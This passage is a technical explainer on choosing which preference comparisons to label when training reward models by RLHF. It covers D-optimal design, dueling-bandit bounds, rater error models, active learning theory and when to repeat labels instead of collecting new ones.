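- In the first, output A has 2 more units of detail and 2 more of length. The effects cancel, so p is 0.5 and the information is 0.25 × 8 = 2.
- In the second, A has 0.2 more of each. The prediction is again a tie, but the information is only 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02.
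- In the third, A has 2 more units of detail and is 1 unit shorter. The score difference is 3, and the information is 0.045 × 5 = 0.23.

The first comparison provides a hundred times as much information as the second, although uncertainty sampling scores them equally. In the first, the rater has to weigh a large difference in detail against a large difference in length, so the answer directly helps estimate the ratio of the weights. The outputs in the second are almost the same, so we learn little about either weight from the rater's choice.

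### D-optimal design

The information matrix has D² entries, and a selection score has to be one number. Statisticians who design experiments have several ways of condensing it. D-optimal design uses the determinant:

score of a batch = det( Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ )

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains geometrically why to maximise the determinant. The weights that remain plausible after labelling form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, and a larger determinant means an ellipsoid with less volume. Shen and colleagues prefer this criterion to A-optimal design, which minimises the total variance of the weights and requires inverting the matrix, and to G-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance among a set of predictions that the developer has to choose in advance.

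Adding one comparison to an existing matrix M multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x

A developer choosing one comparison at a time therefore ranks candidates by the variance of the answer times the variance of the predicted score difference. Unlike the raw information figures above, this score accounts for the labels already collected. Suppose the developer starts with a weak prior (the identity matrix) and collects 100 labels on comparisons like the first one, where A has more detail and more length. Another such label would raise the determinant by only 1%. A label on the third comparison, which has a predicted score difference of 3, would raise it by 20%, because no earlier label tested that combination of features. Uncertainty sampling would still choose the first comparison.

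D-optimal design is closely related to information gain. If the plausible weights follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, their entropy depends on the determinant of the covariance matrix, so minimising the determinant also minimises the entropy. Shen and colleagues use this to justify a version of D-optimal design that includes the information from earlier rounds.

The value of p depends on the weights, which the developer is still trying to learn. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, cite earlier statistical work in which the best set of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model changed strongly with the unknown scores. Developers usually use the current estimate of p, which may be poor in the first rounds. Some methods avoid the problem by leaving out p(1 − p) and using only the sum of x xᵀ. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning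 from Human Feedback* argues that such a design is not guaranteed to be optimal, because it treats comparisons as measurements with constant noise. In the example above, this design would value the third comparison at 5 and the first at 8, when the true ratio is about one to nine.

Each comparison adds information in only one direction, so the determinant is zero until the developer has at least D comparisons. Shen and colleagues add a prior term to prevent this. There are also too many possible batches to check each one for the highest determinant, so they use an approximation. They start with every candidate included, compute how quickly the determinant changes as each candidate's weight is reduced, and keep the ones with the largest effect. This method ranks candidates separately, so it doesn't by itself keep near-duplicates out of a batch.

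### Uncertainty in a large reward model

A reward model built from a language model has billions of adjustable parameters, and its score is not a weighted sum of fixed features. For 7 billion parameters, the full information matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Training an ensemble of complete models avoids the matrix but multiplies the computation needed for training and scoring by the number of models.

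An ensemble needs less compute if its models share almost all their parameters. The models have one common body, which processes the prompt and output, and K small output layers, or heads, each of which turns the result into a score. The heads start from different random values and may train on different samples of the labels. Scoring an output then takes one pass through the body and K very small calculations. However, the heads can differ only in how they use the features the body extracts, so their disagreement doesn't measure uncertainty about whether those are the right features.

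Last-layer approximations make a similar compromise by ignoring uncertainty in every layer except the last. In many reward models, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. The developer treats those numbers as the features and computes x and M from them. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for LLaMA 7B, an open language model, so M has about 17 million entries, and an ordinary computer can store and invert it.

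Shen and colleagues use this approximation. They convert each prompt and output into numbers with a language model, train a small neural network on those numbers to predict preferences, and apply D-optimal design to the network's last layer. After each batch they retrain the whole network, which takes a few minutes for 10,000 labels. They suspect the approximation works because the language model's numbers are already close to features that a simple weighted sum can use. They also caution that it depends on those numbers containing enough relevant information. Suppose two outputs differ only in whether a cited court case exists, and the features don't capture that. Their feature difference x is then zero, and so is the estimated value of asking raters to compare them, even though raters would care a great deal about the difference.

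### Dueling-bandit rules

The scores above rank a pool. Dueling-bandit rules instead decide, as each prompt arrives, whether a label is worth buying at all. A dueling bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which the learner picks two options and finds out only which one won. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, treat RLHF as a problem of this kind. Their algorithm goes through the following steps for each prompt:

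1. Fit the weights w to the labels collected so far.
2. Pick one output at random as a baseline.
3. For every other output, estimate its score advantage over the baseline and add a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Choose the output with the highest total.
4. Compute the uncertainty of that pair, √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). The matrix Σ is the sum of x xᵀ over the comparisons already labelled, plus a small constant on the diagonal.
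5. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold Γ, use the chosen output without consulting a rater. If it is above Γ, draw a new output from the current language model to replace the chosen one, ask a rater to compare it with the baseline, and update the model.

The bonus in step 3 makes the algorithm optimistic, so it tries outputs that might be very good but about which it knows little. Ji and colleagues set Γ so low that, whenever the algorithm skips the rater, the remaining uncertainty is smaller than the gap between the best output and the next best. The output it chooses must then be the best one. With high probability, the number of labels is at most

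Õ(D² / Δ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap in score between the best output for a prompt and any worse one, over all prompts. Õ means the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The formula doesn't include the number of prompts, so the algorithm eventually stops asking. It also doesn't include the number of possible outputs. An earlier bound grew with the cube of that number, which made it useless for language models. The total loss from choosing worse outputs is also bounded, at Õ(D²/Δ).

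Halving Δ, the smallest gap, quadruples the bound, and one prompt whose top two answers are almost equally good makes Δ small for the whole problem. With 4,096 features and a gap of 0.1, D²/Δ² is about 1.7 billion, far more labels than any developer could buy. The bound describes how the number of labels needed grows, but it can't be used to estimate a budget.

The formula also omits a factor that depends on the smallest value p(1 − p) can take. In the proof, the threshold is proportional to this value, so the number of labels grows with the inverse of its square. If score differences can reach 3, this multiplies the number of labels by about 490. The algorithm also requires the value of Δ in advance. When Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest trying a range of values.

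For language models, Ji and colleagues replace most of this with a simpler method, active direct preference optimisation (ADPO). ADPO drops the matrix and asks for a label when the difference between the two predicted scores is below a threshold, which makes it a form of uncertainty sampling. For the other comparisons, the model trains on its own predicted answer, or pseudo-label. The paper prints the condition for requesting a label with the inequality reversed, but raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of labels from 16,000 to 43,000, which fits only a rule that requests labels below the threshold. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover ADPO.

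They tested ADPO on a dataset of about 62,000 labelled comparisons. At a threshold of 1.5, which means asking whenever the model is less than 82% sure, it used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six standard tests of language models. Ordinary training with all 62,000 labels averaged 58.66. This is the basis for the claim that active selection halves the number of labels, but three details weaken it:

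- Ordinary training had already reached 58.60 after about 35,700 labels, so half the labels were nearly enough without any selection.
- Without pseudo-labels, ADPO used 38,000 to 43,000 labels and averaged between 58.44 and 58.50, slightly worse than ordinary training at 35,700. Choosing the comparisons brought no visible gain on its own.
- The whole advantage comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five tests, ADPO averaged 61.7 and ordinary training 62.0.

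### The argument against worst-case designs

Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimal and G-optimal designs have the wrong goal. Both are meant to make the reward model's estimates precise everywhere, and their guarantees have to hold for the hardest possible set of comparisons. If the aim is to predict which output people prefer, many estimates don't need to be precise. Suppose the confidence interval for one score difference runs from 1 to 5, and the interval for another runs from −0.5 to 1. The first interval is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so the preferred output is already clear. The second includes zero, so a label would be more useful there.

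The criticism applies fully to designs that score a comparison only by the width of its interval. It applies less to D-optimal design with the p(1 − p) factor, which gives lopsided comparisons less weight but never stops selecting them. A comparison with a predicted difference of 3 keeps 18% of the weight of a tie, no matter how certain its sign is.

Zhao and Jun divide the variance of each predicted score difference by the square of the true difference, and spread the labels so that the largest of these ratios is as small as possible:

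minimise, over ways of spreading the labels, the largest value of xᵀH⁻¹x / (w·x)²

H is the information matrix per label for a given allocation of labels. G-optimal design uses a similar formula without the denominator. Because of the denominator, a comparison with a large true difference can remain very uncertain, so the labels go to close comparisons. The minimum value of this ratio, ρ*, measures how hard a set of comparisons is.

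The true differences are unknown, so the full algorithm starts with a warm-up round of G-optimal design and then works in stages. At each stage, it uses the current estimate to choose which comparisons to label and sets aside those whose sign is clear. The statistical bound behind the guarantee doesn't hold when earlier answers influence which comparisons come next, so the algorithm ends by collecting new labels for every comparison used in the stages and fitting the final model only to those labels. This roughly doubles the number of labels the stages require.

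With high probability, the final model identifies the preferred output in every comparison in the pool, and the main term in the number of labels is proportional to ρ*. Zhao and Jun describe this as the first instance-dependent guarantee for the problem, meaning one that depends on how difficult the actual comparisons are. Ji and colleagues also call their bound on total loss instance-dependent in the version they published in 2025, but it reflects difficulty only through the smallest gap, while ρ* depends on every comparison and how the features overlap.

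Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. The main term in their method's label requirement matches this limit up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the largest true score difference. That factor is about 3 if the difference is 3 and about 19 if it is 5. The other terms do not match the limit and can be very large. For their artificial pool of 100 comparisons with 15 features, the warm-up formula requires more than six million labels at a 5% risk of failure, while the practical version they tested used 75.

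They also propose a simpler rule that needs no warm-up. It selects the comparison with the highest

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − |predicted score difference|

For the two intervals above, this gives 2 − 3 = −1 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the developer would ask about the second. Zhao and Jun illustrate the possible savings with D comparisons that each depend on a different feature. The true score difference is 1 for all but the last, where it is a small number ε. A developer who chooses by width alone divides the labels almost evenly and can't stop until the last comparison is settled, which takes on the order of D/ε² labels. Under the new rule, the developer stops asking about each of the other comparisons once its sign is clear, and needs on the order of D + 1/ε² labels. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants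 and logarithms.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker comparisons, adding labels in batches of 50 and averaging over 50 runs. Models trained on the comparisons it chose predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained using random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design or two other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design levelled off because it doesn't use the labels it collects, although their formula for it includes the current estimate of the weights. They kept the language model's features fixed and trained only the final weighted sum, so the test doesn't cover training a whole reward model.

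A more basic objection is that Zhao and Jun's guarantee treats every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. In the example above, half of the 200 labels go to a single comparison with a score difference of 0.1. Careful raters would prefer the better output in that pair only 52.5% of the time, so a language model that produced the worse one would lose very little. The guarantee also assumes that the pool contains no exact ties, since settling one would take unlimited labels. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it, and suggest designing directly for the language model's performance.

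Han and colleagues do so for direct preference optimisation. They judge a set of comparisons by the expected score of the trained language model's outputs, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, and the choice of comparisons affects both bounds only through a single information matrix. The developer generates many outputs per prompt, which takes few resources, then uses the matrix to decide how often to ask about each pair. Their analysis covers a first round in which the developer chooses every comparison before any label arrives, and so can't use early answers to improve later questions.

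## How rater errors change which comparisons are worth asking

Rater errors make every label less informative, but some comparisons lose a larger share of their value than others, so errors can change which comparison a developer should ask about next. How the choice changes depends on which comparisons raters tend to get wrong.

### Four error models

Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers output A, and q the chance that the recorded label favours A. In the simplest model, every answer flips with the same probability e, which gives the formula from earlier:

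q = e + (1 − 2e)p

A second model makes errors more common as the outputs get closer in quality. Liu and colleagues describe the usual version, which multiplies the score difference d by a reliability number β:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

When careful raters (β = 1) would pick the better output 90% of the time, a rater with β = 0.5 picks it only 75% of the time. This is equivalent to randomly flipping a careful rater's answers 25% of the time on near-ties, 19% at a score difference of 2.2 and 9% at 4.4. The three-day retest described earlier is weak evidence for the same pattern.

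Errors can also depend on the item, whatever the score difference. A rater with no legal training may have to guess which of two contract summaries is better, even when one is far better.

Finally, errors can consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose a rater skims a fifth of all comparisons and picks the shorter answer in those. If A is shorter and careful raters would split evenly, A wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of 0.41.

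### The information left in a label

In comparison B from the previous section, the plausible reward models were split evenly between predictions of 90% and 10%, and a label from a perfect rater gave 0.53 bits of information. If raters err 20% of the time, the two predictions for the recorded label become 74% and 26%. The pooled prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each half's prediction now has an entropy of 0.83 bits. The information gain is therefore 1 − 0.83 = 0.17 bits, so the developer needs roughly three labels to gain as much information as one label from a perfect rater.

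Comparison C, where all the models expected the same answer, loses far more. Its information gain falls from 0.008 bits to about 0.0001.

We can see why by working out how much a label reveals about the score difference d. A small change in d shifts q, and the shift is easier to detect if q moves quickly and the answers vary little. For a question with two possible answers, the information is the squared slope of q divided by the variance of the answer, q(1 − q). Under the Bradley-Terry model, p changes with d at the rate p(1 − p). Errors shrink that slope by the factor 1 − 2e, so

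information = (1 − 2e)² [p(1 − p)]² / (q(1 − q))

When e is zero, q equals p and the formula reduces to p(1 − p), the factor in the information matrix. An error rate of 20% reduces the information in a comparison with p = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.09, or 36% of its original value. When p = 0.9, q is 0.74 and the information falls from 0.09 to 0.015, only 17% of its original value.

Rater errors remove more information from clear comparisons than from close ones, because most of the information in a clear comparison comes from surprising answers. Out of 100 labels from a perfect rater on the second comparison, 10 would go against the favourite. With a 20% error rate, 26 would go against it and 18 of those would be errors, so a surprising label there is usually wrong. In a tie, only a fifth of the labels on either side are errors.

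Constant errors therefore strengthen the case for asking about close comparisons. Errors concentrated on close comparisons weaken it, and can reverse the ranking:

| Error model | Information, tie (p = 0.5) | Information, clear comparison (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 20% error rate everywhere | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Reliability number β = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 30% error rate on the tie, 5% on the clear comparison | 0.04 | 0.054 |

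If raters never erred on the clear comparison, a 20% error rate on the tie would make the two equally valuable. The last row uses a fixed error rate for each comparison. If the error rate instead falls along a known curve as d grows, the slope of q gains an extra term, which makes the clear comparison even more valuable.

The formula also gives the same result for an error rate of 80% as for 20%. A developer who knows that a rater is usually wrong can reverse the labels without losing information. But developers usually don't know when raters have forgotten a guideline, so they leave the labels unreversed, and the labels, though informative, push the scores the wrong way.

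### What active learning theory proves

Active learning theory studies how many labels a developer needs to train a classifier, which sorts items into two classes. Here the items are comparisons and the classes are "A preferred" and "B preferred". The classifier's error must be within ε of the best available classifier's, and the number of labels needed is usually compared with the number needed under random selection, called passive learning. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of labels needed for the hardest pool of items that each error model allows. Like the dueling-bandit bound, these results leave out constant factors, and most leave out logarithms too.

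If raters never err, choosing comparisons carefully can greatly reduce how many they need to judge. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers until it exceeds the shorter by some number of words, and the developer wants to find that number. If the developer sorts 1,000 comparisons by difference in length and asks about the middle of the remaining range each time, ten questions are enough to find where the preference switches. Random selection needs about 1,000 to get equally close. In general, the number of questions grows with log(1/ε) for the halving method and with 1/ε for random selection, where ε is the allowed error.

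Most classifiers don't allow such savings in the worst case. Suppose that, for each comparison in a set, some plausible classifier differs from the current favourite on that comparison alone. The developer then has to ask about every comparison in the set to rule out the alternatives. Hanneke and Yang call the size of the largest such set the star number. It is 2 for a single cut-off, but infinite for linear boundaries in two or more dimensions. A reward model that adds up more than two weighted features has such a linear boundary, so for the hardest pools, active selection needs on the order of 1/ε labels even from perfect raters. With restrictions on the pool, active selection can again save many labels.

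**Bounded noise** is the mildest error model. Every comparison has a right answer, and the probability of a wrong label can vary between items but never exceeds some b below one half. Hanneke and Yang show that when the star number is finite, errors multiply the number of labels needed by about 1 / (1 − 2b)², which is 2.8 when b is 20% and 25 when b is 40%. The number of labels still grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, so active selection keeps most of its advantage.

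This model suits a rater who has a firm view on every pair and sometimes clicks the wrong button, but not a pool with near-ties, because q is close to 50% for those pairs whatever the error rate.

**Tsybakov noise** allows near-ties but limits how many there are. The share of comparisons with q within γ of 50% can be at most a constant times

γ^(α / (1 − α))

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means fewer near-ties. Random selection then needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2 − α) labels. For α up to one half, Hanneke and Yang prove that active selection needs only (1/ε)^(2 − 2α), whatever the star number, provided the classifier's flexibility is limited. Earlier results had shown a gain of this size only for the easier kinds of classifier.

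Suppose the score differences in a pool of preference comparisons are spread smoothly around zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of comparisons within γ of 50% is then proportional to γ, so α is one half. A constant error rate changes the constant of proportionality but not α. For ε = 0.01, active selection needs on the order of 100 labels and random selection 1,000. Now suppose the error rate rises towards 50% as the outputs approach a tie, with 1 − 2e shrinking in proportion to the score difference. The share within γ becomes proportional to √γ, and α falls to one third. Active selection then needs about 460 labels and random selection about 2,150. The advantage of active selection therefore falls from tenfold to less than fivefold, and it disappears as α approaches zero.

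These errors do so much damage because no selection rule can settle a near-tie without many labels. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes a lower bound by Kääriäinen based on this. Telling a comparison that raters decide 51% to 49% from one they decide 49% to 51% takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, labels. The paper also cites Castro and Nowak's proof that even under Tsybakov noise, the number of labels must in general grow with a power of 1/ε rather than its logarithm.

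In **the agnostic case**, the only assumption about the errors is that the best available classifier disagrees with a share ν of the labels. Random selection needs on the order of ν/ε² labels, and Hanneke and Yang prove that active selection needs at least ν²/ε². Active selection can therefore reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/ν, which is five when ν is 0.2. Halving ε quadruples both label counts. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) had already described such gains as a constant-factor improvement at best.

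For a long time it was unclear whether active selection could achieve even this with the harder kinds of classifier. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it can. The main term in the number of labels it needs is always smaller than for random selection, by a factor proportional to ν.

*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) compares its algorithm with the best possible strategy for the particular problem rather than for the hardest one. The number of labels it needs is within a factor of the optimum, and that factor grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Doing substantially better is computationally intractable in general, even when no labels are wrong. But the guarantee requires the target error to be at least proportional to the noise rate, so it offers little assurance of an accurate model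 if a fifth of labels are wrong.

Only the agnostic case covers raters who err consistently in one direction, and its guarantee doesn't correct their errors, because the best classifier is defined as the one that best predicts the recorded labels. If raters favour short answers, a classifier that also favours short answers meets the guarantee.

### The attraction to unanswerable comparisons

When error rates differ between items, active selection can do worse than random selection. Suppose careful raters would prefer A 90% of the time in each of two comparisons. One is between two summaries of a contract, where raters err 45% of the time, and the other is between two recipes, where they err 5% of the time. Raters will then choose A 54% of the time for the summaries and 86% of the time for the recipes. A reward model trained on these labels without allowing for errors will score the two summaries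 as nearly tied.

Uncertainty sampling will therefore rank the contract comparison first, because its entropy is 0.995 bits and the recipe comparison's is 0.58. But by the information formula, a label on the recipes provides about 170 times as much information. Collecting more labels on contracts doesn't correct the ranking, because the answers keep splitting almost evenly. Random selection would at least limit contracts to their share of the pool.

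If raters are asked about the comparisons on which an ensemble's models disagree, they may still get some that nobody can judge. When the models train on different samples of contradictory labels, each may fit different errors, so they can keep disagreeing about these comparisons. Selecting by disagreement therefore gives only partial protection.

Hanneke and Yang designed their algorithm for Tsybakov noise to avoid this problem. It builds on Kääriäinen's method of asking about the same item until the majority answer is clear. In their setting, asking for an item's label again returns the same label, so they divide the pool into groups of items that probably share a right answer and ask about different items in a group. Applying this method to randomly drawn items could use up most of the available questions on the noisiest groups, so their algorithm also estimates how variable the labels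 are and limits how many questions it asks where they vary most. The algorithm is a tool for proving bounds, and they expect it to need a very large pool of unlabelled items.

### Allowing for errors

The most direct remedy is to account for rater error in the selection score by computing information gain from the predicted labels, q, instead of the careful judgements, p. The developer needs a separate error rate for each kind of comparison, because a single average rate won't help with the contract comparison. A constant error rate lowers the scores of clear comparisons proportionally more than those of near-ties, so correcting for it would move apparent near-ties even further up the ranking.

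When raters split evenly on a comparison, the outputs may be nearly tied or the raters may be guessing, and the votes alone can't show which. The difference matters for selecting comparisons because a label on a real near-tie can still be informative, while a guess provides no information. Comparisons of the same kind with known answers can help distinguish the two cases, as can estimates of each rater's error rate.

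An error term also limits the damage a single wrong label can do. Suppose the reward model predicts a score difference of 3 and the label goes against it. Ordinary training pushes the scores together with a force of 0.95, on the scale used earlier. If training assumes a 10% error rate, the force is only 0.26. At a predicted difference of 6, it drops from almost 1 to 0.02, because an error then explains the label much better than a real preference does. Loss functions with this property are called robust losses. Their drawback is that if a model has confidently learned a forgotten guideline backwards, correct labels will barely change it.

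Other robust methods allow for errors without specifying how often they occur. Liu and colleagues describe versions of direct preference optimisation that train against the worst case within a range of possible distortions of the preferences. They also describe a "doubly robust" method, whose estimates converge on the right values if either its model of people's preferences or its model of the starting language model is correct. All of these methods change how the developer learns from labels it has already bought. Unless the selection score changes too, the developer will still spend its budget on comparisons that raters can't judge.

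A third remedy is to let raters answer "can't tell". *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) analyses raters who may decline to answer or answer wrongly. If they decline more often the closer an item is to the boundary between the classes, the pattern of refusals shows where the boundary is, and the algorithm needs far fewer labels. If the refusal rate levels off near the boundary, that extra gain disappears and the algorithm has to rely on the noisy labels. Raters comparing two outputs may decline because the outputs are equally good or because they don't understand the subject, and only the first reason is evidence about the score difference. Separate buttons for the two reasons would let the developer distinguish them.

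The trained model can abstain as well. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* lets it decline to make a prediction for a fixed penalty, so the developer no longer has to resolve every near-tie. Under this scoring, active selection regains its exponential advantage. This suits a classifier that can pass difficult cases to a person. A reward model has to score every output, although a developer could leave out pairs with uncertain scores when training the language model.

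Finally, the developer can look for comparisons that are easy to answer. *MAPLE*, a method for learning preferences from comparisons and written feedback, uses language to help choose questions that are informative and easy for people to answer.

### Info-Synth and the ideal distance between outputs

Most methods that account for the closeness of two items assume that a larger difference makes them easier to compare. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) that very different items are also hard to compare, because they lack common ground. Their method, Info-Synth, targets pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

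Info-Synth represents each item as a point in space and the rater's preferences as another point, the ideal. The rater tends to prefer whichever item is nearer to it. Let P and Q be the squared distances from the ideal to the two items. In the usual version of this model, the chance of choosing the first item is the logistic function of k(Q − P), where k is a constant, so answers become more reliable as the gap grows. Nadagouda and colleagues instead assume that a rater's perception of each item gets noisier in proportion to its squared distance from the ideal. The chance is then the logistic function of

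(Q − P) / (σ₀ √(P² + Q²))

where σ₀ sets the overall noise level.

Suppose the ideal is at 1 on a line and a rater compares items at r and −r, with σ₀ = 0.5. The item at r is nearer the ideal, so a perfect rater would always choose it.

| Positions of the items | Usual model (k = 0.5) | Info-Synth's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 55% | 63% |
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 and −10 | almost 100% | 63% |

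In the last row, the choice is unreliable because both items are far from what the rater wants. A large difference between the items isn't enough to make the choice unreliable. If one item matches the ideal exactly, the formula gives its highest reliability however far away the other is, so under this model a rater would have no trouble comparing an excellent answer with a terrible one.

Info-Synth maximises information gain, as BALD does, but it calculates a good pair directly instead of scoring every pair in a pool. It places the midpoint of the pair at the current estimate of the ideal, which makes both answers equally likely. It separates the two items along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, and uses a numerical search to set the distance between them. In a rough calculation, each item's distance from the midpoint equals the square root of the total remaining variance,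 so the two items get closer together as the estimate improves.

For text, the method has to find real outputs close to the two target points, because raters can't compare points in space. When the space has many dimensions, it first filters the pool for pairs whose midpoint, direction and separation are near the target values, then computes the exact information gain only for those pairs.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none of which involved people answering new questions:

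- With artificial data and simulated raters, Info-Synth estimated preferences about as well as an earlier method at a very low noise level (σ₀ = 0.001) and clearly better at σ₀ = 0.1. The earlier method was designed for a different response model, which Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge makes it an imperfect baseline.
- On Reddit summaries, they used the stored choices of three raters, who had made 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons. The filtered version predicted preferences about as accurately as scoring every available pair and chose each question much faster. The benefit there was in computing time, not in labels.
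- When tuning the controls of a simulated robot, Info-Synth followed the intended path more accurately than random selection or scoring a pool of candidates. A program supplied the preferences, choosing at random when two paths were equally accurate and almost always correctly when one was much better.

The robot results don't depend on large differences being hard to judge, since such differences were easy for the program. Nadagouda and colleagues illustrate that difficulty with a diagram but don't test for it in people. A test would give the same raters comparisons at many distances and check whether they become less consistent at both extremes. For now, the evidence for avoiding near-identical outputs is stronger than the evidence for avoiding very different ones.

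## Repeating a comparison or asking a new one

A developer who doubts a label can pay a second rater to judge the same comparison, or spend the money on a comparison nobody has judged yet. Most research on this choice concerns classification, where every item has one correct class and simulated raters make the errors. Its findings apply to preferences only to the extent that comparisons have right answers.

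### What extra votes buy

Suppose each rater errs independently 20% of the time. A majority vote of three is wrong when exactly two raters err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

Five votes reduce the error rate from 20% to 5.8%, but two votes don't reduce it at all. Two raters agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong in only 5.9% of cases. When they disagree, the developer has to choose at random, which brings the overall error rate back to 20%.

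A third vote can't overturn two that agree, so asking a third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same 10.4% error rate as always asking three, but needs 2.32 labels on average instead of 3. Stopping as soon as one answer has three votes gives the same error rate as always collecting five votes, but needs 3.63 labels on average instead of 5.

A majority vote of three raters removes the most errors when each rater errs about 21% of the time. More accurate raters leave fewer errors to remove, and a majority of raters who are nearly guessing is little better than a guess. Voting also helps less when raters differ in accuracy. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives a formula showing that three raters who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time have a majority that is right 90.2% of the time. The best rater alone would be right 90% of the time with a third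 of the labels.

Repeating comparisons lowers the error rate but leaves fewer labels for new ones. With 1,000 labels, a developer can cover 1,000 comparisons once or about 430 under the 2.32-label rule. The bounded-noise result from the previous section implies that a 20% error rate multiplies the number of comparisons needed by roughly 2.8, and a 10.4% rate by roughly 1.6. Labeling each comparison once therefore takes fewer labels: about 2.8 for every one that error-free raters would need, compared with about 3.7 (1.6 × 2.32) under the rule.

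On the same rough measure, repeating a comparison becomes cheaper than asking a new one if preparing the new one costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a label. Generating two more outputs costs far less than that, but paying an expert to write a prompt could cost more.

### When repeating wins

Sheng and colleagues compared relabelling items with labelling new ones on 12 classification datasets. They simulated raters with a constant error rate and trained decision trees on the labels. On a dataset of mushrooms, when 100 items were already labelled and raters erred 40% of the time, relabelling those items improved accuracy more per label than adding new ones. Adding new items improved accuracy more when 50 items were already labelled and raters erred 20% of the time.

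Sheng and colleagues explain this by the shape of the learning curve. Accuracy rises steeply with the first items, so new ones are valuable early on. Once the curve flattens, better labels help more than additional items. When a new item cost three times as much as a label and raters erred 40% of the time, collecting five labels per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the twelfth.

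Adding more preference data can also stop helping. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset brought almost no gain, while adding curated pairs kept improving the reward model. Label quality is therefore a plausible bottleneck, though the experiment didn't test repeated labels.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found a weaker case for repetition. They used the early-stopping votes described above and compared strategies at equal labelling cost. With simulated raters who were right only 55% of the time, repeating helped on 5 of 12 real datasets. They identified three conditions that matter:

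- **The model's flexibility.** Suppose a model has to learn the age at which people count as senior citizens. If it can only choose one cut-off, scattered errors barely move the cut-off, and new people near the boundary help locate it. A model that can divide ages into arbitrary ranges will learn the errors as well. In simulations with 50 features, logistic regression did best with single labels, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with repeats. Even logistic regression gained from repeats on the five real datasets above, which all had at least 100 features.
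- **The raters' accuracy.** Repeating helped decision trees most when raters were right roughly 65% to 75% of the time.
- **The budget.** Repeating did better with small budgets. Single labels overtook it at about 60,000 labels when raters were right 75% of the time, and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time. With enough items, the model could learn the pattern despite the errors.

Sheng and colleagues trained only decision trees in their main experiments, which partly explains why they found repetition so useful. Their mushroom experiments also stopped at just over 5,000 labels, which may have been too early for single labels to overtake repeated ones.

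It isn't clear which approach suits a reward model better. Its billions of parameters make it very flexible, which favours repeating comparisons. But random label reversals had little effect in Wu's experiment, which suggests that a reward model built on a trained language model learns random errors less readily than a decision tree does. For training on a large pool of cheap comparisons, single labels look like the better default.

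Test data is different because errors there distort the measurement itself. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that reliable evaluation can require many raters per item. On one dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

### Why uncertainty sampling gets stuck

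Active selection could in principle make this choice case by case if it ranked labelled and unlabelled comparisons together. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, show that uncertainty sampling fails at this. Suppose the model is least certain about a comparison that already has three votes for output A. The developer asks again, and the fourth rater probably picks A too. The majority label stays the same, so the training data and the retrained model do too. The same comparison ranks first again, and the developer can spend the rest of the budget on it.

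The score is flawed because it measures the model's uncertainty without accounting for how settled the votes are. Ranking items by the entropy of their votes alone can also fail. An item with a 600-to-400 vote has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while one with a 2-to-1 vote has 0.92 bits, so this rule assigns the next rater to the item that already has 1,000 labels. In a test by Sheng and colleagues, such a rule eventually did worse than spreading repeat labels evenly across items.

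They replaced entropy with the probability that the current majority is wrong. They assume that, before any votes, every long-run share of votes for A is equally likely. After a votes for A and b for B, that share follows a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution. The score is the probability that the share is below one half if A leads, or above one half if B leads. It is 31% for two votes to one, 6% for three to none, and less than one in a billion for 600 to 400.

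Multiplying this score by the model's uncertainty and taking the square root worked best. With raters who erred 40% of the time, average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for spreading repeats evenly, 76.4% for the vote score alone and 78.8% for model uncertainty alone. These rules only determine which labelled item to repeat, not when to move on to a new one.

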